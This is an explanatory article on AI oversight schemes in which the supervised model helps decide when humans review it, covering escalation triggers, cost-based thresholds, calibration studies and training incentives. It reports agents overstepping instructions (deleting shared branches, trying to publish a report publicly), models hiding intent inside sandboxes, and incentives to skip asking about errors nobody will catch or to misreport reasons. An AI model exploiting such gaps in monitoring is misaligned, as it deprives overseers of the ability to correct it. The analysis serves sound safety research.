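# Oversight schemes where the supervised AI controls when it is supervised

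## Who decides when a person looks

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor what it does and can stop, correct or overrule it. In many systems, nobody watches continuously. A person looks at a case when prompted, often because the AI itself asks a question, reports low confidence or raises an alert. In those cases, the AI influences which of its own actions a person sees. Coding tools, clinical software and industrial alarms all include such arrangements.

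Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal log of mishaps with Claude Code, its coding agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by running commands and editing files). A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and it can exist on the programmer's own machine, on a shared server, or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a search pattern to pick some out, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. Suppose a person sees such a command before it runs only if the agent asks. The agent has already read the instruction as covering the deletion, so it has no reason to ask, and people may learn of the command only after a colleague finds their work deleted.

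### The trigger and the reviewer

Escalation means passing a decision or action to a reviewer, either a person or a separate model, before it takes effect. Every escalation scheme has a trigger, which starts the escalation, and a reviewer, who judges the case. Discussions of "keeping a human in the loop" tend to focus on whether the reviewer is expert, attentive or accountable, but these qualities matter only for cases that are escalated.

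Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has one setting for when it must ask for approval and another for who answers, the user or a second AI agent. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system, where it may act without permission. When it needs to go outside the sandbox, it files a request. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes having the second agent answer these requests as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox and the rule about when to ask stay the same, so commands that ran unseen inside the sandbox before the swap still run unseen afterward.

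The user can just as easily keep answering in person and change when Codex asks. If the user switches it from asking before any command outside a trusted set to asking only at the sandbox boundary, the user reviews different cases. If the user sets it never to ask, the user reviews none.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied 7. A better reviewer could have improved only the verdicts on those 720, because the other 9,280 never reached it. Trębacz and colleagues note that a model that hides its intent may act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not look. Actions inside the sandbox go unreviewed because the sandbox limits the damage they can do.

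### Kinds of trigger

The question of who starts the exchange predates language models. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) treats it as one of the central problems in systems where control passes back and forth between person and machine. The paper reproduces a ten-step scale of automation from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At step 8, the computer acts and tells the person afterwards only if the person asks. At step 9, it tells the person only if it decides to. The steps differ only in who initiates the report, since the computer is equally free to act at both.

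For present-day AI the triggers run from those that depend wholly on the supervised model to those that hardly depend on it.

**The model decides to ask.** Anthropic gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip when the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not have the figure for the cap, so it may pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. Nothing outside the model forces it to pause, and it could instead guess the cap and resubmit the charge.

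**The model asks to cross an enforced boundary.** For example, a coding agent with no network access tries to download a file. The operating system blocks the download, and the agent requests permission. The download won't happen without the request, so the agent has a reason to ask. The agent can still avoid asking by finishing the job another way inside the boundary, which may be harmless or may be worse than the download.

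**A confidence score falls below a limit.** A bookkeeping program might read scanned invoices and estimate the probability that it read each amount correctly, with the firm sending every reading below 95% to a clerk. People set the limit, but the program produces the score, so if it reads a smudged 7 as a 1 and reports 99%, the clerk never sees the invoice.

**A separate model checks the agent's actions before they run.** Claude Code now uses such a classifier by default on most of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user got a prompt about what to do next. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic strips out the agent's commentary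 so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action. The classifier does not check file searches or edits inside the project folder.

**A fixed rule can require a person's approval for certain types of action.** For example, a user might let an assistant read their calendar freely but require approval before it sends anyone an invitation. The user is asked to approve every invitation, whatever the assistant thinks of it.

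**People review a case because it was drawn at random or because they became curious about it.** An accounts department might recheck a random one in fifty expense claims, or a programmer watching an agent might see something odd and press stop. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with around ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%.

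To find out how much a trigger depends on the supervised model, it helps to ask who supplies the evidence, who applies the rule to it, and who could stop the trigger from firing.

| Trigger | Who supplies the evidence | Who applies the rule | Who could keep it silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's decision to ask | The supervised model | The supervised model | The supervised model |
| Request to cross a boundary | The supervised model, by what it attempts | The operating system, which blocks the action | The supervised model, by staying inside; anyone who widens the boundary |
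| Confidence score and limit | The supervised model, if it produces the score | Software, with a limit that people set | The supervised model, by scoring itself too high; anyone who lowers the limit |
| Separate model | The record of requests and actions | The separate model | The separate model, by misjudging; anyone who exempts actions from it |
| Fixed rule on action types | The action, as software records it | Software | Whoever writes the rule; the supervised model, if it finds an action that the rule omits |
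| Random draw | Nobody | A random-number generator | Whoever sets the rate |
| Person's choice to look | Whatever the person can see | The person | The person; the supervised model, if the person sees only its reports |

Escalation is self-triggered when it happens only if the supervised model asks for it or produces the signal that causes it. The first three rows of the table are self-triggered, although the enforced boundary prevents the model from silently acting outside it. A trigger is independent when the supervised model can neither set it off nor suppress it by its own judgement or report. Fixed rules are independent even though the model picks the action, because the model's view of its chosen action doesn't affect whether the rule triggers escalation. The last row is independent only when the person can see the work in some way other than through the agent's account of it.

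Real products mix these triggers. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 paused for a person's approval while running. Some asked before every action, some at a sandbox boundary, and some when a command matched a list of dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues name one product, Microsoft's Agent Framework, that has built-in support for escalating to a person based on the agent's own confidence.

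Several triggers can also sit inside a single rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the following:

escalate if and only if *p* < *τ*, or the action is on the list of irreversible actions, or its cost is greater than *B*

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the action will succeed, *τ* is the lowest acceptable value of *p*, and *B* is the amount the agent may spend on its own. Because the conditions are joined by "or", any one of them is enough to send the action to a person. An overconfident agent can defeat the test on *p*, but an irreversible action still reaches a person if the list includes it. The agent can't control the price used in the spending test if a payment system reports it. If the agent forecasts the cost itself, the test relies on the agent's own estimate, as the test on *p* does.

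A request for review can also be blocked before it reaches a person, even when the agent is right to ask. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes software built from several agents, in which a written specification lists the checkpoints for human review. The sample specification includes a predefined checkpoint, which stops any agent about to write a note, and another that operates only when an agent asks for review. The agent's request goes first to an orchestrator, the component that coordinates the agents, which decides whether to pass it to a person. The orchestrator may itself be a language model.

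### Two errors, one of them visible

A trigger can fail to send a case to a reviewer when it should (a missed escalation), or send a case that the model could safely have handled alone (a needless escalation).

| | Should have gone to a reviewer | Model could safely have handled it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalated** | Useful escalation | Needless escalation |
| **Not escalated** | Missed escalation | Rightly left alone |

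Reviewers see only the cases the AI escalates. They can estimate how many of these requests waste their time, but not what share of the cases needing review it failed to escalate, because those are mixed in with a much larger number of harmless cases that reviewers also don't see. Needless requests annoy reviewers immediately, while a missed case stays unknown unless its harm comes to light. Most of the pressure to adjust the trigger is therefore toward escalating less.

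An escalation can be worthwhile even if the reviewer approves the action. A programmer may approve the deletion of a branch and still be glad to have been asked. So the 713 approvals in OpenAI's snapshot do not show that 713 escalations were needless. They are even weaker evidence about the 9,280 sandboxed actions that were not escalated. If one in a thousand of those had deserved a reviewer's attention, there would have been about nine missed escalations, more than the seven actions that the reviewer stopped. The true rate may be far lower, but it cannot be determined from the 720 reviewed cases.

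The same blind spot affects attempts to measure triggers. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions, and the classifier let 17% through. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excluded oversteps that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Finding them requires reviewing cases that no trigger selected, for example by random audit.

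### The case for letting the model ask

The most obvious reason to rely on self-triggered escalation despite these problems is the number of actions agents take. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve each action once agents work through long chains of them, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by risk and reversibility. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) writes that when sessions last for hours or run in parallel, the person approving commands becomes the bottleneck.

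People who try to check everything also check badly. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though this figure alone proves little because most of those commands were probably safe. The company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own code, so carelessness in ordinary work may be milder. But their lower stakes don't easily explain the decline over the session, which suggests that each unnecessary prompt makes people less likely to consider the next useful one properly.

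A model that asks rarely, and at the right moments, would take up less of that attention. It also has information that nobody else has when it is needed. In the expense example, the agent lacked the figure for the cap, and no administrator would have thought to write a rule for that. There is some evidence that models act on such information. Across 500,000 sessions, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though the company adds that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments. Of the stops, 35% offered the user a choice between approaches, and only 11% sought approval or confirmation before an action. Most of these stops help get the task right, which is valuable but different from warning a person about a dangerous step.

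The argument has a precedent in aviation research. Inagaki cites a point by William Rouse, an engineer who worked on cockpit automation, that a person with attention to spare for directing a machine aid could probably do the job with little help from it. The aid is most useful to people who are too busy to manage it, so it sometimes has to act without being asked. The same is largely true for someone running several coding agents at once. But Inagaki also points out that computers fail. If the computer has authority over when control changes hands, the operator may have to watch it all the time in case it switches at the wrong moment, which brings back the burden the scheme was meant to remove.

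An agent can ask for help only with difficulties it recognizes. If it is unsure whether "old branches" includes those on the server, it can ask, but if it mistakenly believes the server's branches are its own, it sees no reason to. Anthropic lists this mistake among the honest ones its classifier should catch. Readiness to ask also varies between models. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) reports that two models from the same family, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-397B, differed by 25 percentage points in the level of confidence at which they in effect chose to act alone, and that size did not predict the direction of such differences. A firm that upgrades its model may therefore change when the agent asks for help, even if it changes no settings.

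In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) raise a more basic objection to designs in which the agent decides when to bring the person back in. They hold that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that human "can independently see into the loop". This seems right as an objection to relying on self-triggering alone. It is a weaker argument against having the model ask at all, since a fixed rule or a separate check can still operate when the agent also asks questions. The harm comes when people treat the agent's silence as evidence that all is well and remove the other triggers.

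## Confidence, costs and the threshold for asking

Suppose a model completely shares its user's interests and always picks the option that is best for the user on average. It should still ask before some actions, because it will sometimes be wrong, but not before every action, because answering takes a person's time. How sure it needs to be before acting alone depends on how much harm a wrong action would do compared with the burden of answering a question.

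### Deriving the threshold

Let *c_w* be the cost of a wrong action, *c_l* the cost of the person's time (*l* for labor), and *p* the probability that the model is right. Assume for now that a right action costs nothing and that the person always gives the right answer. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c_w*, and asking costs *c_l* every time. Asking is therefore cheaper when *c_l* < (1 − *p*) × *c_w*, which rearranges to:

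ask if and only if *p* < 1 − *c_l*/*c_w*

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If the model's probability of being right, *p*, is below this threshold, the model asks instead of acting. Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo and Harang Ju prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold minimizes expected cost if the model estimates *p* correctly. A model whose training rewarded something other than the user's savings might use a different threshold even if it knew *p* exactly.

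Suppose the bookkeeping program that reads scanned invoices can have a clerk check a reading for $1. If a wrong payment costs $4 to correct, the cost ratio is 4 and the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If it costs $20 to correct, the threshold is 95%. A reading that is 90% likely to be right has an expected error cost of 40 cents in the first case, so the program should pay the invoice. In the second case the expected error cost is $2, more than the $1 check, so the program should ask the clerk.

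If an action's failure would be a thousand times as bad as the burden of a check, the threshold is 99.9%. Distinguishing a model that is right 99.9% of the time from one that is right 99.5% of the time takes thousands of checked cases, and few organizations have that many for rare, drastic actions. This is a good reason to keep a fixed list of irreversible actions that are always checked, instead of relying on an estimate of *p*.

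### What a biased estimate does

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the bookkeeping program is well calibrated, nine in ten of the readings it gives 90% confidence are correct. If it instead overstates its chances by 10 percentage points, a threshold of 75% lets it act alone when its true chance of being right is only 65%, and a threshold of 95% lets it act alone when its true chance is 85%.

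| | Cost ratio 4 | Cost ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threshold | 75% | 95% |
| True probability above which it acts, if 10 points overconfident | 65% | 85% |
| True probability above which it acts, if 10 points underconfident | 85% | It never acts |
| Expected cost of a wrongly unescalated case, mid-range | $1.20 | $2.00 |
| Cost of asking the clerk | $1.00 | $1.00 |

The same bias does five times as much damage per affected case at the higher ratio, because each mistake costs five times as much. The bias is also harder to correct. At a ratio of 4, a firm that knows about it can raise the limit on stated confidence from 75% to 85%. At a ratio of 20, raising the limit doesn't work. The program can't report more than 100%, so it reports 100% for every reading whose true probability is 90% or more, and no limit can separate a 92% reading from a 99% one.

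Underconfidence at a ratio of 20 sends every invoice to the clerk, since even a certain reading comes out at 90%.

### Chow's reject option

The threshold rule comes from research on character recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (C. K. Chow, 1970) described the best rule for a machine that may decline to classify an input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule in modern notation. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the machine should reject whenever its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. Setting *c* to *c_l*/*c_w* gives the escalation threshold. The 2020 paper assumes that *c* is below one half. With two possible answers, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so asking can be worthwhile only if an error costs more than twice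 as much as a request.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds. Raising the threshold from 90% to 91% sends another batch of cases to a person, and the machine had about a 9.5% chance of getting each one wrong. Adding up the expected errors in every such batch from the current threshold to 100% gives the expected number of errors among the cases the machine keeps, without anyone checking them. This would solve the problem of invisible missed escalations if the probabilities were exact.

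In practice, confidence scores are estimates. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, survey the later research and conclude that Chow's rule is not appropriate for scores estimated from data. They prefer to set the threshold using error rates measured on labelled cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer, because a single threshold does not give the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. The bookkeeping program, for example, might need more confidence to read a digit as a 1 than as an 8.

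Hendrickx and colleagues also distinguish ambiguous cases from novel ones, which differ greatly from anything in the training data. A model can be confidently wrong about a novel case. One remedy is a separate filter that compares each case with the training data before the model processes it. The filter does not depend on the model's confidence, but it can't learn from the model's mistakes, so it tends to miss ambiguous cases that look familiar.

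### Where language models set the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds that eight language models in effect apply. They drew cases from records of human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A prediction counted as right if it matched the record. They used a fifth set, about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, only as a side check.

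Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700, and then made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. The researchers plotted each model's escalation rate against the accuracy given in the hint and fitted a straight line. They call the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation the model's implicit threshold.

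| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

The last column follows from the threshold formula. The prompts gave no costs, so no particular threshold was correct, but the models' behavior implied very different costs. GPT-5-mini acted as though a mistake were about twice as bad as an interruption, and GPT-5-nano as though it were eleven times as bad. A threshold over 100% means that the fitted escalation rate stayed above 50% even at perfect accuracy, and no cost ratio justifies asking when the answer is certain to be right. The straight-line fit is rough, since several models' escalation rates did not fall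 steadily as accuracy rose.

To estimate how accurate the models believed they were, the researchers removed the hint and found the hinted accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. The method assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's belief about its accuracy, so a model that becomes more cautious whenever it lacks a statistic would look underconfident.

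The errors in models' self-estimates were much larger within some groups of cases than on average. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but the error ranged from 38 points too low in one group of loan applications to 27 points too high in one group of Wikipedia comments. A firm that checked only the average would not notice that a model was asking needlessly about some loans and failing to ask about comments it was misjudging. Self-estimates also did not predict thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its own accuracy at 97%, the highest of the eight models, but still had one of the two highest thresholds.

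### Telling and training models to use the rule

The obvious remedy is to tell the model what mistakes cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence saying that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the correct confidence threshold for answering. They also let the models reason more before answering. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

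| | Neither | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Neither the cost figure nor more reasoning helped Qwen much on its own. With only more reasoning, it predicted better but escalated less, so it acted without asking in too many cases. It needed both the cost figure and enough reasoning to work out what the figure implied. GPT-5-mini, which does some reasoning even at its lowest setting, benefited from the cost figure alone. Even with both changes, Qwen got about one choice in five wrong and GPT-5-mini about one in eight.

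Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behavior, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on written calculations that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio, and compared the result with 1. With the original wording of the costs, the trained model chose correctly every time on all four main datasets, including the film ratings, which it had not seen in training. Its lowest score across all wordings was 98.3%.

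Without the hint, accuracy fell from 100% to about 84% on the two datasets tested. The model still wrote out the calculation and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, *p*, usually between 75% and 85%. Often the exact figure made no difference. At a cost ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so a model that invents 80% will escalate, which is nearly always right. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, and the invented figures were mostly above it whatever the true accuracy, so the model usually acted, and it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The overall figure of 84% is higher because most of the ratios tested were easy. The training taught the model to apply the threshold but not to estimate *p*, and outside an experiment there is usually nobody to supply it.

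Alternatively, the model can supply only its confidence and software can apply the threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They asked ten models questions, awarding one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining, and deducting *λ* points for a wrong answer. The best policy is to answer only when confidence is at least *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 points and 95% for a penalty of 19. This is the same threshold rule, because compared with a right answer, abstaining loses one point and a wrong answer loses 1 + *λ*.

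The models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, even when prompted to use their confidence to decide. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same, as it should, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues used software to apply the formula to that confidence, all ten models scored better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. GPT-5-nano's average score at high penalties, scaled to the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. But all ten models still scored below zero, which is what a model that never answered would have scored. The software made the decision to abstain depend on the penalty, but it didn't correct the models' overconfidence. The ten models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond better to penalties.

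A model's choice to abstain may also be a weak sign that it is wrong. In tests reported in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered factual questions and could then abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 85% of the questions it had got wrong, but also on 65% of those it had got right. The corresponding figures for Gemma 4 31B were 17% and 14%. If every Gemma abstention went to a reviewer, about 47% of the answers reviewed would be wrong, compared with 42% in a random sample.

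### Whether the person would do better

So far the person has always been right. Suppose instead that the person has a probability *q* of being right about the case. Asking now costs *c_l* + (1 − *q*) × *c_w*, and it is cheaper than acting when:

*q* − *p* > *c_l*/*c_w*

Asking is worthwhile only when the person's advantage over the model on the case is large enough to justify the person's time. Even well-calibrated confidence gives only *p*, the probability that the model is right, which isn't enough to determine that advantage.

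In the earlier invoice example, a clerk's check costs $10 and a wrong payment costs $100, so asking is worthwhile only if the clerk is more than 10 percentage points more likely than the program to read the amount correctly. One invoice has an amount in unusual handwriting. The program has a 70% chance of reading it correctly, and the clerk, who knows the supplier, has a 95% chance. A second invoice has a coffee stain over the amount, and neither the program nor the clerk can read it well.

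| | Program right | Clerk right | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual handwriting | 70% | 95% | $30 | $10 + $5 = $15 | Ask |
| Coffee stain | 60% | 62% | $40 | $10 + $38 = $48 | Act |

No confidence limit handles both invoices correctly. The program is less sure about the stained invoice than about the handwritten one, so any limit that sends the handwritten one to the clerk also sends the stained one. A limit of 65% would send only the stained invoice, which is the wrong one.

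Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the name "learning to defer" for training a model to compare its own likely performance with a person's when deciding whether to hand over a case. They showed that the older approach, which applies the same penalty every time the model hands over a case, is the special case in which the person does equally well on every input. Their example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and is often wrong about a form that lacks pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing that form, the model should decide the case itself despite its low confidence. The same reasoning applies to systems that choose which scans a clinician reads.

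In one experiment, Madras and colleagues trained models to predict whether defendants would reoffend and simulated a human decision-maker who was unreliable about younger defendants. The models that learned to defer handed over more of the cases where the decision-maker was reliable and fewer of the cases where the decision-maker was unreliable. The best of them, combined with the decision-maker, were more accurate than either the decision-maker or an ordinary model alone, even though the decision-maker was less accurate overall than the ordinary model.

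When there is no penalty for asking the person, the model should defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, built a training method around this rule, in which "defer" is one more answer the model can give. They tested it on small photographs in ten categories, using labels from crowdworkers to simulate a person who was right about 95% of the time, less often for cats and more often for horses. The model and the simulated person together reached 96.3%. When they instead trained a model without regard to the person and sent each image to whichever of the two had the higher estimated confidence, the pair reached 95.1%, no better than asking the person about every image. The gaps are small, but they suggest that training a model alone puts effort into cases the person would handle well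 anyway.

Confidence alone is sometimes enough to decide when to ask for help. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied chains in which a model that uses little compute can pass a case to one that uses more. They showed that a confidence threshold works as well as the best possible rule if the first model is least confident on the cases where the second has the greatest advantage. This condition holds when the second model is equally reliable on everything. It can fail when the second model is a specialist, or when some cases are so noisy that no model can do better than chance.

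Applying these results to human oversight requires a record of how the reviewer performs on different kinds of case, and few organizations keep one. Each extra request may also lower *q* for the next one, since Anthropic's paid testers grew less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they saw more prompts. If the reviewer approves everything, the review returns the model's own answer. Then *q* equals *p*, and the formula correctly implies that asking is never worthwhile. The sensible response is still to fix the review, because the reviewer has no chance to do better if the model stops asking.

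### Updating the estimate during a task

An agent can judge its chances before it finishes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyzes a small model that can hand a task to a larger one partway through. The reviewer here is another model, but the costs have the same form. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the system updates its estimate of the probability that the finished answer will be right. It learns to do this from past answers marked right or wrong, using signals such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the larger model takes over. At the last token, the threshold is *q* − *c_l*/*c_w*, as in the invoice example.

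Earlier in the task, continuing has a benefit that the simple formula leaves out, because the next few tokens may show whether the model is on track. Shaikh proves that the best policy still uses a threshold at each step, although the threshold may rise or fall during the task. The proof assumes that the signals are independent given whether the answer will be right, which isn't true of real tokens.

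The main result is an upper limit on the cost of miscalibration. If the threshold is set where handing over and continuing to the end have equal expected costs, errors in the confidence estimate add at most the cost of a wrong answer multiplied by the estimate's average error. For example, if a wrong answer costs $20 and the estimate is off by 5 percentage points on average, the added cost is at most $1 per case. Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule.

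The bound shows that accurate estimates limit the damage, but it doesn't show whether improving the estimates helps more than improving the rule. In Shaikh's own simulation, a simple rule that ignored the value of waiting handed over too early and reached 93.4% accuracy, while the best rule, using the same accurate estimates, reached 96.0% at lower cost. The conclusion is more convincing for systems that already have a reasonable rule.

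Another simulation shows why overconfidence is damaging. Shaikh made some of the small model's failures produce the same signals as its successes. As these confidently wrong cases rose from zero to 30% of failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the handover rate fell from 47% to 37%. Someone watching only the number of requests might have thought the model was improving.

Good average calibration alone does not prevent this. A model that is right 78% of the time and reports 78% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help decide which cases to escalate. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It penalizes a model whose confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, as well as one that is too confident overall.

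The test on real models covered less than the theory. It used two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 257 short programming tasks. Handing over partway reached about 75% accuracy with 30% fewer generated tokens than letting the small model finish and then passing on its least confident answers. The running estimate got better at separating successes from failures as the small model wrote more. It ranked a random success above a random failure about half the time at the start, which is chance level, and about 76% of the time by the end. Shaikh used one fixed threshold throughout, so the test did not cover the best stopping policy. It also did not test the prediction that the method's advantage shrinks as calibration gets worse, so the evidence for the main conclusion is still the proof and the simulation.

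The programming test also showed how much the value of asking depends on the reviewer. The small model failed 97 of the tasks, and the larger model failed 43 of those as well. Even with a perfect estimate of the small model's chances, more than two in five of its failures would have gone to a reviewer that couldn't fix them.

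## Incentives to ask or stay silent

The rule for when to ask assumes that whoever decides bears the consequences of every wrong action. Training penalizes a model only for the mistakes that somebody finds, because the reward depends on what a grader can observe. The grader can always observe the model's questions. If training penalizes every question but only some errors, asking will look worse than it is.

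### When only found errors count

Let *d* be the probability that somebody finds an error in a case the model did not escalate. The expected penalty for acting is then *d* × (1 − *p*) × *c_w*, while asking still costs *c_l*. The policy that earns the most reward is:

ask if and only if *p* < 1 − *c_l*/(*d* × *c_w*)

When *d* is 1, this is the ordinary escalation threshold. The table uses the invoice program again, where a clerk's check costs $1 and a wrong payment costs the firm $20.

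| Share of unescalated errors found | Average penalty per wrong payment | Threshold that earns the most reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 | 95% |
| 50% | $10 | 90% |
| 10% | $2 | 50% |
| 5% | $1 | 0% |

The best threshold for the firm is 95% in every row. Suppose the firm finds one error in ten, and the program is 60% sure of a reading. Paying the invoice without a check costs the firm an expected $8, which a $1 check would have avoided. But the program's expected penalty is only 80 cents, so it does better by not asking. If the firm finds one error in twenty, the program gains nothing by asking even when its reading is certain to be wrong.

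These figures are an illustration derived from the cost rule, not measurements of a real model. They don't depend on the model being hostile or knowing that it is being graded. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having an incentive toward a behavior if the training signal makes that behavior more likely, which requires neither assumption. A grader who misses an error scores it as a success, and training then reinforces whatever the model did, including not asking.

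Better calibration doesn't solve the problem, because even a program that estimates *p* exactly will compare it with the wrong threshold. The detection rate also varies between errors. A supplier will complain about an underpayment but may keep quiet about an overpayment. If the program can distinguish these cases, training will teach it to ask least about the errors that nobody else is likely to catch.

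### Raising the penalty

The obvious correction is to punish found errors more heavily. If the firm finds one wrong payment in ten, charging the program $200 for each one it finds brings the average penalty per wrong payment back to $20 and the threshold back to 95%. Agarwal and colleagues trace this reasoning to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, who analyzed crime as a choice made by weighing the gain against the chance and severity of punishment.

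*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives the corresponding condition for an agent that can misreport its reasons for an action. The agent gains *V* if a reviewer accepts a bad action and loses *L* if an audit exposes the misreport. If honest and misleading reports take equal effort to write, misreporting has no expected benefit once the probability of detection reaches *V*/(*V* + *L*). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 19, detecting 5% of misreports is enough.

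The firm needs to know *d* to set the penalty correctly, and it can estimate *d* only by checking cases the program did not escalate. If the firm assumes it finds 10% of errors but really finds 2%, the $200 penalty produces a threshold of 75% instead of 95%.

Heavier penalties can also weaken the checking. Agarwal and colleagues model two agents in training, a solver that produces answers and an auditor that decides whether to check them. The solver gets some benefit from a persuasive wrong answer but loses reward if the auditor catches it. The auditor earns reward for catching wrong answers but loses some for each audit and each false alarm. If penalties make the solver always behave well, auditing only reduces the auditor's reward, so the auditor learns to stop, and the solver no longer risks losing reward for wrong answers.

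The auditor and solver are in balance when the audit rate equals the solver's benefit from misbehaving divided by the penalty. If the benefit is 2 and the penalty is 10, the auditor checks 20% of answers, and doubling the penalty cuts this to 10%. The solver's rate of good behavior at the balance point doesn't change, because it depends only on the auditor's rewards. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust both agents' rewards during training. In a small coding system built on Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced false or unsupported output by up to 52% compared with their best baselines. A heavier penalty reduces auditing only if the auditor learns from its rewards when to check. If people fix the audit rate in advance, the penalty doesn't affect it.

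### How training can remove abstention

Search agents, which answer questions by looking up documents, provide some of the clearest evidence that rewards can suppress a model's requests for help. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) gave such agents 21 million Wikipedia passages, up to four searches per question, and the option to abstain. For some questions, the researchers removed the passages that supported the answer, so that abstaining was the right response.

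Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. The researchers then trained it with an exact-match reward, which gives one point if the answer matches the reference and nothing otherwise. Within 100 steps, abstention fell to between 3% and 14% across three runs.

An exact-match reward gives zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so guessing is better whenever the guess has a chance of being right. The threshold was zero because an error was penalized no more than an abstention, just as it is zero for the invoice program when the average penalty falls to the price of a check. The experiment therefore supports the general rule that models stop asking when the average penalty for an error is low enough. It doesn't directly test what happens when errors go unfound, because the grader found every error. The training questions also all had answers in the collection, so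 the model may have partly learned that an answer always exists.

The lost abstentions were also less useful than the drop suggests. Every model that Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present, so most of the original abstentions would have happened either way.

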